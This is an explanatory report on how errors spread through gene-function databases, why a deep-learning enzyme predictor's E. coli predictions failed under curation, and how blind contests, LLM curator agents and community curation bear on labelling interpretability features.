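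The number of correct entries therefore grows a little more slowly than the database does. When the database grows by 1%, the number of correct entries grows by only (1 − e)%. Over the whole period the total grows by a factor of N/n₀ and the number of correct entries by a factor of (N/n₀)^(1−e). Dividing the second by the first gives the correct share, so

wrong share = 1 − (N/n₀)^(−e)

Now suppose instead that software may copy only from the n₀ original entries, which have experimental support. No label is then more than one copy away from an experiment, and the wrong share is e × (1 − n₀/N), which never exceeds e. With e = 5%, the two policies compare as follows:

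| Growth of the database (N/n₀) | Wrong share, copying from any entry | Wrong share, copying only from experimentally supported entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% | 4.5% |
| 100 times | 21% | 5% |
| 1,000 times | 29% | 5% |
| 10,000 times | 37% | 5% |

The difference comes from the length of the chains. If software copies from any entry, the average label in a database that has grown a thousandfold is about seven copies away from an experiment (the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9). Each copy is 95% reliable, so a label that far from an experiment has about a 70% chance of still being correct (0.95 to the power 6.9).

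In this model, earlier errors also spread to more entries. An error that enters when the database has M entries will affect N/M entries on average by the time the database has N. In a database that grows to a million entries, an error in entry number 2,000 ends up in about 500 entries, while one in entry number 500,000 ends up in about two. The wrong number on the yeast protein got into Swiss-Prot in 1993, before most of today's sequences existed, so it had a long time to spread.

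A copying error rate of 5% cannot explain the worst cases. Rembeza and Engqvist tested the enzyme class EC 1.1.3.15 in the laboratory, where 17 of 1,058 sequences had experimental support. For growth of about 62 times, the model predicts that 19% of labels would be wrong, but Rembeza and Engqvist inferred at least 78%. Copying alone would produce that share only if the error rate e were about 37%. It seems more likely that a few large mistakes near the start spread to much of the class.

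Gilks, Audit and colleagues published a proper probabilistic treatment of the problem in 2002. They applied it to a simple model of a database and concluded that annotation accuracy falls as the database grows, as it does in the formula above, which treats all entries as equally likely sources. Their 2005 paper, *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, extended the model to databases arranged in levels to compare quality between the levels.

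*Clustering the annotation space of proteins* mentions an analysis suggesting that errors may spread "at an exponential rate" as databases grow. In the simplified model, the share of correct labels falls by 3.4% of its current value each time the database doubles. If the database doubles at regular intervals, this decline is exponential over time, but slow. Half the labels are wrong after 20 doublings, when the database is about a million times its original size.

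The least realistic assumption is that sources are chosen at random. Real programs copy the label from the closest match, which should make each copy more reliable. But if protein B closely resembles A, C closely resembles B, and so on, the last protein in the chain may have little in common with the one that a laboratory tested.

### Restricting the sources

Brown and Sjölander recommended in 2006 that software copy a label only where solid experimental evidence supports it. GO now requires its curators to follow a similar rule when they infer a function from sequence similarity. Jones and colleagues estimated that this method is far more error-prone than the others.

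The restricted policy looks better in the table than it would in practice, because the table uses the same 5% for both policies. If only a few sources are allowed, many proteins will have no close relative among them, and copying a label from a distant relative is riskier. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* gives an idea of how many. It compared 10.6 million bacterial proteins that had an EC number with proteins whose EC number had experimental support in UniProt. About two million, or 19%, shared less than 35% of their sequence with the nearest confirmed protein with the same EC number.

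In the thousandfold case, though, direct copies would have to be wrong 29% of the time before the restricted policy lost its advantage. A database can also give distant relatives a general description instead of the full label, as Brown and Sjölander suggest. For a group of uncharacterised receptors (proteins that detect signals at the cell's surface), they would write "GPCR of unknown specificity", where GPCR is the wider family, and add the names of the related receptors. This gives a biologist less information, but the information is much more likely to be true.

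"Experimental support" for a label should count only if the experiment tested the function that the label describes. The structure of AllA was determined experimentally, but that experiment did not test which product the protein releases. A program that accepted any protein with an experimental paper would therefore have accepted the wrong enzyme number. A GO evidence code applies to one annotation rather than to the whole protein, which helps if the curator has checked that the paper tested that particular function.

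UniRule, the system behind TrEMBL's family rules, labels a protein by applying the curators' rule for its family instead of copying a neighbour's label. Every unstudied member of the family gets its label directly from the rule, so no chain of copies forms. If the curators find a mistake in the rule, they can correct it once instead of looking for thousands of copies.

But a mistake in a rule affects the whole family at once. A family pattern can also match a protein that does not belong to the family, as the signal peptide in Alt a 1 shows. According to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, experts carefully review many of the pipelines that produce annotations from indirect evidence, including UniRule. Reviewing a rule is a good use of an expert's time because one check covers every protein the rule labels, but it does not show whether each protein fits the rule.

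A record of where a label came from is only useful while that source exists, and labels often outlast their sources. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank and found that 73% had structured information on where their annotations came from. About 10% of those pointed to a record that had since been removed or merged with another. This is not an error rate, because some of the removals had nothing to do with errors. Pop and colleagues argue that databases should record the particular data behind an inference, not just that software made it, so that they can withdraw the inference if the data turn out to be wrong.

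### Placing functions on a family tree

Copying labels only from studied proteins does not solve the problem of duplicated genes, because the nearest studied protein may still be the copy with a different job. A family tree of the genes can tell the copies apart. Brown and Sjölander argued for this approach in 2006. Few people used it then because building a tree took far more computing and expertise than a database search, and laboratories had already invested heavily in systems that copied from the top match.

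GO now does this on a large scale with a method called PAN-GO (Phylogenetic Annotation using GO), the source of the IBA annotations. For each family of related genes, a curator looks at a tree showing how the genes descend from a common ancestor, along with any experimental annotations they have. She marks the branches where she thinks a function was gained or lost. Genes below a gain are annotated with the function unless they are also below a loss.

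Suppose an ancestral gene duplicated before mice, humans and fish separated, so that each species has a copy A and a copy B. Laboratories have shown that copy A breaks down a certain sugar in mice and fish, but nobody has tested any copy B. The curator marks a gain of this function on the branch leading to the A copies, so the human A gene gets the function and the human B gene does not. A program that copied the function from each gene's best match might have given it to both. If the A copy in one group of fish has since lost an amino acid that the reaction needs, the curator can mark a loss on that group's branch.

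Every PAN-GO annotation depends on an experiment on at least one related gene. Version 1.0 of the human set covered 82% of protein-coding genes, 14 points more than the 68% covered by experimental evidence alone. In 2025, *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* introduced version 2.0, which covers 84%. A gene counts as covered if it has even one annotation, and in version 2.0 only 47% of human genes have one in all three aspects.

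Coverage is lower elsewhere, averaging 78% of genes in vertebrates, 49% in bacteria and 35% in archaea, a group of single-celled organisms that laboratories have studied much less. The main limit now seems to be a shortage of experiments rather than curators, because curators had reviewed 11,036 of the 11,952 families with experimental annotations by July 2025. Software can also place genes from other genomes on the existing trees, and UniProt has done this for all its proteomes. These placements have the code IEA because no curator has reviewed them individually.

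None of these figures measures accuracy. The method depends on the tree being right, and Brown and Sjölander warn that trees become unreliable when they include proteins that share less than 25% of their sequence. It also depends on the curator's judgement about how far up the tree to place a gain. If she places it too high, some genes below that point will be labelled with a function they lack. But she records this as a single decision, which is easier for somebody else to check than a chain of copied labels.

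### A rule for copying labels between features

Software does not currently need to copy labels between features. On Neuronpedia, a labelling model usually writes each label from passages that activated that feature, so no chain of copied labels forms. A chain could form indirectly if researchers trained labelling models on existing labels, which a later section covers. Copying would also save little money on ordinary labels, since EleutherAI estimated that a million of them cost as little as $160.

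Tested labels are another matter. Somebody who has spent an afternoon writing new passages for a feature, or changing its activity and watching the output, will want to reuse the result when a new dictionary comes out. The obvious method is to look for a feature in the new dictionary with nearly the same direction and copy the label across. This is annotation transfer, and the experience of gene databases suggests the following rule:

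*Copy a statement about a feature only from a feature on which somebody tested that same statement, and record which feature that was.*

Under this rule, a catalogue could copy the tested statement about the word "schema" from the illustrative record for feature 90150 to a similar feature in a second dictionary. If a feature in a third dictionary resembled the one in the second, a program would have to compare it directly with 90150 before copying the statement.

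The rule against copying from copied labels matters most for a large catalogue. If researchers tested 50,000 features and software spread their labels over the 50 million entries on Neuronpedia, the catalogue would be a thousand times the size of the tested set. Assuming the same 5% error rate, the model gives about 14.6 million wrong labels without the rule and about 2.5 million with it. Nobody has measured the real error rate for copying labels between features, and it could be much higher than 5%.

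One reason to expect a higher rate is absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. A "tennis" feature in a small dictionary might be active on rackets, while its closest match in a larger dictionary is not, because the larger dictionary has a separate racket feature. The copied label would then be wrong about rackets even if the two directions were nearly identical. Duplicated genes pose a similar problem, because their sequences can match closely even when the genes have divided a function between them.

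Copied labels are much easier to check for features than for proteins. A biologist who copies a function to a new protein usually lacks the resources to repeat the experiment on it. A researcher who copies a label to a new feature can run the original test passages through the model again and measure the new feature's response, provided that the catalogue kept the passages. If the response matches the label, the label now has its own evidence. If not, she can correct the label before anyone copies it again.

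## Has machine learning made automatic gene annotation reliable?

A neural network trained on millions of labelled proteins could learn which amino acids matter for a reaction, and so avoid the mistakes of a program that copies the label of the best-matching protein. Such networks score very well on test data but have done much worse on proteins that nobody had characterised. The clearest case concerns the bacterium *E. coli*.

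### A predictor for unknown enzymes

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, built DeepECtransformer, a program that predicts a protein's EC number from its sequence. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, but its input is amino acids instead of words. Kim and colleagues took about 22.5 million labelled enzymes from UniProtKB, covering 2,802 EC numbers, and randomly assigned 80% to training, 10% to tuning and 10% to the final test.

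They measured precision, the share of a program's predictions that are right, and recall, the share of the true labels that it finds. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

DeepECtransformer had a precision of 0.971 and a recall of 0.952, for an F1 of 0.961. DIAMOND, a program that searches for similar sequences, had an F1 of 0.734. Its precision was slightly higher (0.981), but it found only 59% of the labels, so DeepECtransformer's advantage was entirely in recall. DeepECtransformer's F1 fell to 0.809 when every EC number counted equally, because it did worse on EC numbers with few examples.

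Kim and colleagues then ran the program on 1,569 *E. coli* proteins whose functions biologists had not properly established, and it predicted EC numbers for 464 of them. From the predictions that looked practical to test, the team picked three at random, one from each of three broad classes of enzyme. All three proteins carried out their predicted reactions in a test tube.

One of the three was YciO, which Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied more than a decade earlier. According to *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025), she knew from that work that the prediction was wrong, which led her and her colleagues to check the rest.

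### What the curators found

de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, went through 453 of the predictions one at a time.

| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UniProt already had the same function | 136 | 30% |
| Right, but vaguer than the UniProt entry | 27 | 6% |
| Right, and supported by papers that UniProt had missed | 3 | 1% |
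| Undecided | 42 | 9% |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 | 26% |
| The same EC number repeated on proteins that do not fit it | 126 | 28% |

Thomas describes an earlier version of the analysis, in which 135 results were already in UniProt and 148 were repetitions. The categories changed slightly before publication, but the overall conclusion did not.

Only three of the 453 predictions were both right and new to UniProt. Most of the predictions already in UniProt were in the release that supplied the training data, so the program may have memorized them. In total, 166 predictions (37%) were right in some sense. Even if all 42 undecided predictions turned out to be right, the total would be 46%.

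The curators' checks were mostly simple, but each drew on information outside the sequence:

- **Does the organism make this substance at all?** The program labelled the protein YjhQ as an enzyme that makes mycothiol. *E. coli* does not make mycothiol, and the other genes for making it are missing from its genome.
- **Does another gene already do the job?** The program gave YrhB the same function as the known enzyme QueD. When biologists disabled the gene for QueD, the activity disappeared, so YrhB cannot be doing the same work.
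- **How often does the label occur?** The program labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of signalling enzyme. None of the 12 resembles a histidine kinase, and experiments had already shown that eight do something else.
- **What do the neighbouring genes do?** In bacteria, genes that work together often sit side by side. YjdM, the second of the proteins from the laboratory check, is rarely near genes for the chemistry that the program assigned to it, except in *E. coli* itself.

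The repeated labels suggest that when the program had little evidence, it assigned labels that were common in its training data. The curators checked which protein families the 12 belonged to, because *E. coli* has 29 annotated histidine kinases and repetition alone did not prove a mistake.

YciO is the most instructive case because a laboratory test had supported the prediction. The program predicted that it had the same function as a related enzyme, TsaC, which carries out the first step in modifying certain RNA molecules. Kim and colleagues measured YciO's activity and found it higher than the published figure for the corresponding enzyme from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*. de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared YciO with *E. coli*'s own TsaC under similar conditions and found it 20,000 times slower, making 0.14 nanomoles of product per litre per minute against TsaC's 2,800.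 Living cells still need TsaC even when they make extra YciO. The weak activity may be left over from a shared ancestor of the two proteins.

Of the three laboratory confirmations, one held up (YgfF), one is doubtful (YjdM) and one is almost certainly wrong about what the protein does in the cell. Even if all three had held up, a random sample of three would have been weak evidence that the program is reliable. If only 37% of its predictions were right, three picked at random would still all be right about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

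### Why a score of 0.96 did not reveal this

The test used only enzymes with known EC numbers, and every number had at least 100 examples in the data. Kim and colleagues later used the program on *E. coli* proteins of unknown function, which might not be enzymes or might have EC numbers with fewer examples. The program labelled at least two proteins as enzymes that are not, a structural protein and one that switches genes on and off.

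The random split probably made the test easier too. With millions of sequences, many test proteins would have had close relatives in the training set, which makes them easier to annotate. Kim and colleagues did report that their program beat the older tools on sequences unlike those in training, but those tools are a weak baseline.

The labels used as correct answers were also a problem. Swiss-Prot had only 226,325 enzyme entries that met the team's criteria, so it contributed at most about 1% of the sequences. Nearly all the rest came from TrEMBL, where software had assigned the labels. A high score on this test therefore shows that the network's labels match those of older software, including where the older software is wrong.

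Finally, an ordinary score treats each protein separately, so it can't reflect that 12 proteins in one bacterium have the same doubtful label, or that the bacterium lacks the rest of a pathway. A curator notices both because she knows what else is in the cell.

The program is still useful. It predicted, for instance, that an algal protein labelled as a lactate dehydrogenase was really a malate dehydrogenase, and Kim and colleagues confirmed this in the laboratory. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues agree that it successfully assigns known functions to proteins like those it was trained on. They distinguish this from finding the function of a protein with no characterised relatives, which current methods mostly fail to do. Prabakaran and Bromberg reached a similar conclusion in *Functional profiling of the sequence stockpile*. They assembled pairs of proteins that probably share a function but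 resemble no annotated sequence, and tested whether prediction tools would describe both members of a pair alike. Most tools failed, including those based on deep learning.

Networks that come close to the right answer often miss its most specific part. de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite a finding that models of this kind predict the first two parts of an EC number accurately but not the more specific last two. In one of their own cases, DeepECtransformer got the first three parts of a sugar kinase's number right but assigned it the wrong sugar, which is another example of overprediction.

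The re-examination is limited to one program and one bacterium, and a group that disputed one of the predictions carried it out. Some of a program's errors could also be detectable. When de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues measured how much each amino acid influenced a prediction, they found that correct predictions typically depended on a few positions, often known active sites, while no position had much influence on the wrong ones. A database could perhaps use that difference to withhold a label, although nobody has yet shown how many errors this would catch.

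### CAFA: predict first, test later

Biologists have had a better kind of test since 2010. The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA) is a recurring contest, and *ProLanGO*, a 2017 paper on one prediction method, describes its three phases:

1. The organisers publish protein sequences whose functions are unknown or only partly known. Contestants have about four months to submit GO terms for them.
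2. Submissions close, and everybody waits, usually for 6 to 12 months, while laboratories around the world go on publishing experiments.
3. The organisers find the proteins that have gained experimental annotations since the deadline and score the predictions against them.

CAFA's design came from a similar contest for protein structures. *Characterizing the state of the art*, on the first CAFA, attributes that contest's success partly to having people predict results that did not exist yet, because over-training is easier when a hidden test set is built from old data. Under this design, the 136 predictions by Kim and colleagues that were already in UniProt would have earned no points.

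Organisers published the results of two rounds in 2026. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) reports the fourth, in which 70 research groups entered 148 methods, covering 46,205 proteins. The round's five-year waiting period was the longest so far. Predictions had clearly improved since the second round in all three aspects of GO, but some methods from the second and third rounds still ranked in the top ten.

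The fifth round ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and brought in many more contestants. In *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge*, De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026) found that the best predictions were more accurate than in any earlier round. They credit networks trained on protein sequences, accurate predictions of protein structure, and the growing number of experimental annotations that curators have recorded. They also scored the methods on a strict set of unpublished annotations, which is the safest way to rule out answers that contestants could have looked up.

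In both rounds, contestants did worse on proteins that already had some experimental annotations and later gained more in the same aspect. Few methods seem to make good use of the existing annotations, which might have made these proteins easier. A sixth round opened on Kaggle in October 2025, as Friedberg (2025) announced in *The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation*.

CAFA scores only proteins that somebody studies during the waiting period, and biologists do not choose their proteins at random. If no laboratory had tested YjhQ in that time, a contestant would not have lost marks for the mycothiol label. A contestant can also lose marks for a correct prediction that nobody has confirmed yet.

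### GO keeps the predictions out

The GO Consortium works closely with CAFA and knows how well the best methods perform, but it still does not accept their predictions. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* explains that the predictions are not yet precise enough for GO annotations, and cites a study by de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues as evidence that published accuracy claims did not hold up under careful curation.

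GO already contains millions of software-assigned annotations, so it does not object to all software. Unlike software that applies a rule to a whole protein family, a network has no rule for curators to correct, and its mistakes are scattered across individual proteins, as they were in the *E. coli* predictions. Others in the field have been more willing to use networks. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues write that networks trained on protein sequences are becoming mainstream tools for spreading known functions to other proteins, and cite ProtNLM on UniProt's website as an example.

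GO's maintainers have another reason to be careful about adding model predictions, which is that developers now use GO to train and check AI models. For example, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative trains a language model called rBio by rewarding it when its answers agree with GO. If GO included other models' predictions, a system like rBio would partly be learning to agree with their guesses. This would recreate the chains of copied labels described in the previous section, but they would be much harder to trace.

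### Language models as curators

Besides predicting a function from a sequence, machine learning can do a curator's reading and writing. For this work, a language model has to correctly record evidence that is already in the text. Two trials of this seem to support opposite conclusions.

*Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* (Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2024) presented a system that drafts new terms for the Gene Ontology (GO) and similar vocabularies. The system looks up related material in existing vocabularies and other texts, and a language model then writes a definition and proposes links to other terms, according to the review *Recent Advances in Knowledge Representation and Management in Healthcare*. The GO Consortium reports in its 2026 paper that some of the definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and that only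 the more expert of the curators who judged them noticed, so a catalogue that relied on less experienced reviewers would have accepted them.

The second trial gives much more reason for optimism. Balhoff and Lapp (2026), in *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes*, worked on descriptions of anatomy. A paper on fossil animals might say that the crown of an upper jaw tooth is recurved, and a curator would translate that into one term for the part and another for its quality. Human curators manage only about two such anatomical characters an hour when they have to consult the literature.

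The test used a gold standard from 2018 that the original curators had agreed on after discussing every case. It has 203 characters with 463 possible states, drawn from seven studies of vertebrates. Balhoff and Lapp gave each of five models (three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI) the papers, the vocabularies and the written guide that the human curators had used. The models worked as agents that could search files, run programs and revise their own work. One of the programs checked that every identifier existed and matched its name.

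Balhoff and Lapp had used the first 50 characters to improve the set-up, so they scored the agents only on the others, which have 344 states. The results were as follows:

- All five agents fell within the range of the three human curators on nearly every measure.
- The three Anthropic models clearly beat two of the humans on three of the four measures, and at least matched them on the fourth.
- The best human, who was also the most thoroughly trained, stayed ahead of every agent, by a clear margin on two measures.
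- On the main similarity measure, the agents scored about twice as high as the older language-processing program from the 2018 study.

The two best models cost $0.26 and $0.43 per character, compared with about $54 for a curator who has to consult the literature, at an assumed $100 an hour. The models' costs do not include checking their work.

Their main similarity measure compares the terms that lie above two annotations in the vocabulary:

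similarity = terms above both annotations ÷ terms above either

Each term's set contains the term itself and the terms above it. The measure gives partial credit for a near miss, which is sensible if the curator chose a slightly too general term, but it can score a serious mistake too highly. For example, the GO term for proteins that switch on genes copied by RNA polymerase II has six terms in its set. The matching term for proteins that switch such genes off also has six, and the two sets share four of their eight distinct terms. An annotation with the wrong one of these terms would score 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, although it means the opposite of the correct one.

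The DRAGON-AI result is still relevant, although its models were at least a year and a half older and the newer ones are probably better at definitions too. Balhoff and Lapp's agents had a different task. They chose from existing terms, including some that the original curators had requested for this very material, and a program could catch an invented identifier. DRAGON-AI's models wrote new definitions, and no program can tell whether a new definition is subtly wrong. The results were also judged differently, with experts reading the definitions for mistakes and a formula measuring how close the agents came to an agreed answer.

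Balhoff and Lapp also acknowledge that the gold standard has been public since 2018, so the models may have seen parts of it in training. They reply that the agents visibly looked up and compared terms as they worked. This is some reassurance, but a model that looks terms up can still benefit from having seen the answers. There is good evidence that agents can match descriptions to an existing vocabulary about as well as a typical trained curator, but it is still unclear whether they can extend the vocabulary. The GO Consortium has begun using an agent to help research and create terms, with software that validates the changes, and is still evaluating it.

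### A blind test for feature labels

A feature catalogue could use CAFA's order of events, with labels first and evidence afterwards, without the long wait. CAFA has to rely on whatever laboratories happen to publish, but the organisers of a contest for labels could commission the tests themselves. The following is a sketch of how that might work:

1. The organisers draw features at random from a dictionary and mix in some random directions as decoys, for which the right answer would usually be "no label". The *E. coli* case shows why decoys matter, since the program's original test contained no proteins that were not enzymes.
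2. Labellers, whether people or models, submit a label for each feature by a deadline. They also state how confident they are and what they expect to change in the network's output if somebody raises the feature's activity.
3. After the deadline, testers who do not know who wrote which label write new passages that should activate the feature if the label is right, and similar passages that should not. They run these through the network, and then carry out the interventions.
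4. The organisers score statements about activation separately from statements about effect. They also score features with earlier tested statements separately from untested ones, as CAFA does for partly annotated proteins.
5. A reviewer reads each labeller's whole list for patterns that no single score would show, such as one label on a dozen features that respond to different things.

Labellers have to make a prediction in step 2, so they decide in advance what change in the output would count against their label.

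Such a contest would need only about 385 randomly chosen features to estimate the share of correct labels to within five percentage points at 95% confidence (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05²), even if the catalogue held millions. Most of the work would be writing and checking the passages. Language models could draft them, as long as no model wrote the passages used to test its own labels.

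## Who curates gene databases, and how are mistakes corrected?

GO still relies on people to turn experimental results into annotations, although AI agents can now do some of a curator's work. Most of these people are professional curators at databases in the GO Consortium, such as UniProt, FlyBase and MGI, the mouse genome database.

### From a paper to an annotation

The annotation that Cadps does not take part in exocytosis began with a 2005 paper in the journal *Neuron*. The researchers studied mutant mice, including the adrenal gland cells that release adrenaline and similar hormones, and concluded that the protein helps load the hormones into vesicles, the small sacs from which a cell releases them.

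The first step in annotating a paper is deciding whether it contains anything to annotate. *PomBase in 2026* (Carme, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 2025, software at PomBase, the fission yeast database, had collected 14,780 papers that mention the organism, and curators had set aside more than half of them. Of the papers set aside, 3,258 described experiments on other species, and many others were reviews or descriptions of methods.

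The curator then identifies which gene product the experiment concerned, which can be difficult. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe a study of nerve growth in mouse and rat cells. Two of its DNA samples were donated by others, and the paper did not give their species. Curators had to ask the authors, and the sequences turned out to be human.

The curator bases the annotation on the methods, results and figure legends, and uses the introduction as background. She annotates only what the experiment showed, but she can add context, such as the cell types in the Cadps record, without needing a new term.

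Software checks the finished record against GO's rules, but it cannot check the curator's judgement. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite MacCullen, who found that GO curators varied considerably on a test set of annotations, and that the variation did not correlate with their education or experience. GO's member groups therefore hold regular exercises in which curators annotate the same paper separately, compare the results and agree on the best annotations.

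Later experiments complicated the Cadps annotation. Mice have a second, very similar protein, CAPS2. *Localization of the Priming Factors CAPS1 and CAPS2 in Mouse Sensory Neurons* reports that adrenal cells lacking both proteins release far fewer vesicles, and that adding either protein back restores release. CAPS2 probably compensated for the missing Cadps (also called CAPS1) in the original mice. In some nerve cells, which mainly use Cadps, losing it alone reduces release. The annotation accurately records one experiment on one kind of cell, but a reader who ignored the cell type would draw the wrong conclusion about the protein. MGI's data still included the annotation in February 2013.

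GO curators extracted annotations from about 15,000 papers in the three years to July 2025, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*. After removals by curators, the number of experimentally supported annotations rose by about 138,000, to 1.14 million. Papers take more work to curate than they used to. A typical small-scale paper on fission yeast covers three times as many genes as in 2000 and yields twice as many annotations.

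### Researchers who annotate their own papers

PomBase has two curators and one developer, so since 2012 it has asked researchers to annotate their own papers. They use Canto, a web tool designed so that databases for other species could use it too (Rutherford, Harris and colleagues, 2014, *Canto*).

*Community curation in PomBase* (Lock, Harris and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers help annotate their own papers. Software finds new papers every day, and a curator picks out the suitable ones. Within a few days, the corresponding author receives a personally addressed email with a link. The author or a co-author lists the genes in the paper and adds annotations, guided by prompts in ordinary biological language. A PomBase curator checks the annotations, often adds to them, and discusses the changes with the author.

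The response rate to PomBase's requests to authors rose from 18% at the end of 2013 to 50% by 2019. By December 2025, authors had accepted 57.2% of requests, though accepting a request does not mean finishing the work. *WormBase 2017* reports that WormBase, the database for the worm *C. elegans*, got annotations for 16% of the papers it asked about in a two-year pilot (362 of 2,282). That is close to PomBase's early rate, so a low response at the start may be normal.

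WormBase sent one email for each paper, while PomBase sends reminders every few months, and some authors respond only to the fourth or fifth. Authors were most likely to respond if PomBase contacted them within three months of publication, probably because the people who did the experiments are often students or junior researchers who soon move on. Lock and colleagues made several changes at once and had no control group, so we can't tell which change helped most. PomBase also has a loyal audience of about 2,000 researchers. In a 2013 survey, 81% of respondents used the site at least weekly.

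Lock and colleagues found authors as accurate as professional curators but less thorough. The authors' mistakes they describe mostly concern GO's and PomBase's conventions. For example, one author recorded a mutant yeast as resistant to a chemical because it grew better than another mutant. PomBase compares mutants with normal yeast, and this one grew no better than normal. Authors also caught curators' mistakes, such as a result attached to the wrong mutant. The assessment was not a blind test and comes from the team that runs Canto, but they check every submission and so are well placed to notice errors.

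### Students who challenge one another

The Community Assessment of Community Annotation with Ontologies (CACAO) recruited mostly undergraduates. *Crowdsourcing biocuration* (Ramsey, McIntosh et al., 2021) reports on 39 competitions held between 2010 and 2018. Teams of students read papers and submitted GO annotations, and rival teams could challenge any entry they thought was wrong. A team earned points only for correct annotations and for challenges that corrected an entry. Instructors acted as judges, and the annotations they approved went into GO.

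| Route | People asked or recruited | Output | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canto, 2012–2025 | Authors of fission yeast papers | 26,981 annotations from 1,293 papers | A PomBase curator, in discussion with the author |
| CACAO, 2010–2018 | 792 annotators at 23 colleges and universities | 11,123 annotations from 2,879 papers, of which 4,913 entered GO | Rival teams and 50 judges |

Only 44% of the students' annotations reached GO, but not all the others were mistakes, since CACAO also rejected annotations that GO already had. Ramsey and colleagues found that the accepted annotations used more specific terms than other manual annotations in GO. This was partly because judges accepted only the most specific term that a paper supported. A specific term can still be wrong, and the researchers report no separate measure of accuracy for the accepted annotations.

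The students made the biggest difference where GO had few curators. They contributed nearly half of the roughly 1,000 annotations for viruses that infect bacteria. Their requests also led to 49 new GO terms, which curators had used more than 650 times by 2021.

### Open wikis

CACAO ran on GONUTS, a wiki that a group at Texas A&M University built so that biologists who did not know GO could annotate genes in their own field. The same group ran EcoliWiki, a wiki about the genes of *E. coli*. Both wikis depended on volunteers to start editing, but each CACAO course brought GONUTS new contributors.

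WikiProteins, a 2008 project for annotating proteins on an open wiki, had Wikipedia's founder Jimmy Wales among its authors. *New feel for new phyla*, a genomics column published soon afterwards, called the project very promising, but Ramsey and colleagues list it among the less successful efforts. They blame the mismatch between volunteering and the work that wins academics funding and promotion.

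That explanation fits the projects that lasted. Authors who use Canto get their work into a database that they and their colleagues use every week, and CACAO's students were usually taking a course. In both projects, somebody also asked for a specific piece of work and then checked it. This comparison is informal, though, because nobody has tried these methods on the same group of people.

### Finding and correcting mistakes

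Anyone can report a mistake to GO through its help desk or its public issue list on GitHub. After CACAO participants questioned how GO defined and arranged its terms for biofilms (layers of bacteria that stick to a surface), the editors reorganised the whole group of terms. PomBase's authors sometimes ask curators to remove annotations they consider unimportant or misleading.

Curators also look for mistakes themselves. They review existing annotations when:

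- new experiments contradict them;
- GO changes its guidelines;
- GO retires a term;
- a gene's recorded sequence changes substantially.

Software regenerates the automatic annotations at every release, so they reflect any corrections to the rules. GO can make these corrections because its member groups control their own annotations. By contrast, the archive where Schnoes and colleagues found nearly all the wrong labels still in place keeps what each laboratory submitted.

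For about the past five years, GO has put more effort into reviewing whole branches of its vocabulary with experts. Many corrections now come from these reviews, so the annotations in one area of biology can change a lot in a single release while the rest change little.

### Why analyses must cite a release

GO keeps dated copies of its releases on its own site and on the research archive Zenodo. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Gene Ontology Data Archive* (2026) contains the release of 25 March 2026 as a single 21.8 GB file, with a checksum that lets users confirm their copy is intact. PomBase updates its website daily but keeps monthly copies going back to 2018.

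Enrichment analysis, a common use of GO, shows why these copies are necessary. A biologist takes a list of genes, perhaps those that become more active in a disease, and checks whether any GO term is more common among them than chance would predict. Suppose a genome has 5,000 genes, 100 of them annotated to DNA repair, and her list has 200 genes. By chance, about four of the 200 would be annotated to DNA repair (100 × 200 ÷ 5,000). She finds 12 and concludes that DNA repair is involved.

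A year later, curators have annotated another 200 genes to DNA repair, and three of them are on her list. She now finds 15 DNA repair genes, when 12 would be expected by chance. The ratio has fallen from 3 to 1.25, although her gene list and method are the same. Anyone who repeated the original analysis without knowing which database release she used would think she had made a mistake.

A permanent link also helps readers identify a release when the printed date is wrong. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* compares two releases and dates the older one 2025-11-03, but the link beside it leads to the 2022-11-03 release, so a reader can tell which release the figures came from.

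### Who pays for curation

Public research grants pay for most gene databases, and a grant can shrink or end while new papers continue to appear. PomBase's staff curated 822 papers in 2014 and 29 in 2025. Carme and colleagues attribute the decline to a decade of falling funding, though the 2025 figure probably also reflects the time curators spent on models of biological pathways. In some recent years, authors have annotated more papers than the staff have. In May 2025 the US government cancelled the grant behind FlyBase, along with many others at Harvard University, which administered it. FlyBase asked its users for donations and was still publishing releases in March 2026.

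Databases can also fund themselves through subscriptions. The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR), which covers a widely studied plant, lost its main US government grant and has charged institutions for access since about 2014, through the non-profit Phoenix Bioinformatics. It releases new annotations to everyone about a year after subscribers get them. Subscription income means TAIR does not depend on one funder, but other databases have to wait for the latest data or pay for it.

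Lock and colleagues discuss the objection that community curation only moves the cost from the database to the papers' authors, who are also paid from grants. They answer that an author and a curator together produce better annotations than either would alone, and that authors learn to use the database well. This is plausible, but they have not compared the two ways of working on the same papers.

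### Reviewing and disputing feature labels

A feature catalogue with reviewed labels would need to name each reviewer, preferably with an ORCID, a permanent public identifier for a researcher. PomBase records ORCIDs for its contributors, and by 2020 seven laboratory heads had cited their annotation work in grant proposals. Interpretability researchers might also contribute if they could cite a list of the labels they had reviewed.

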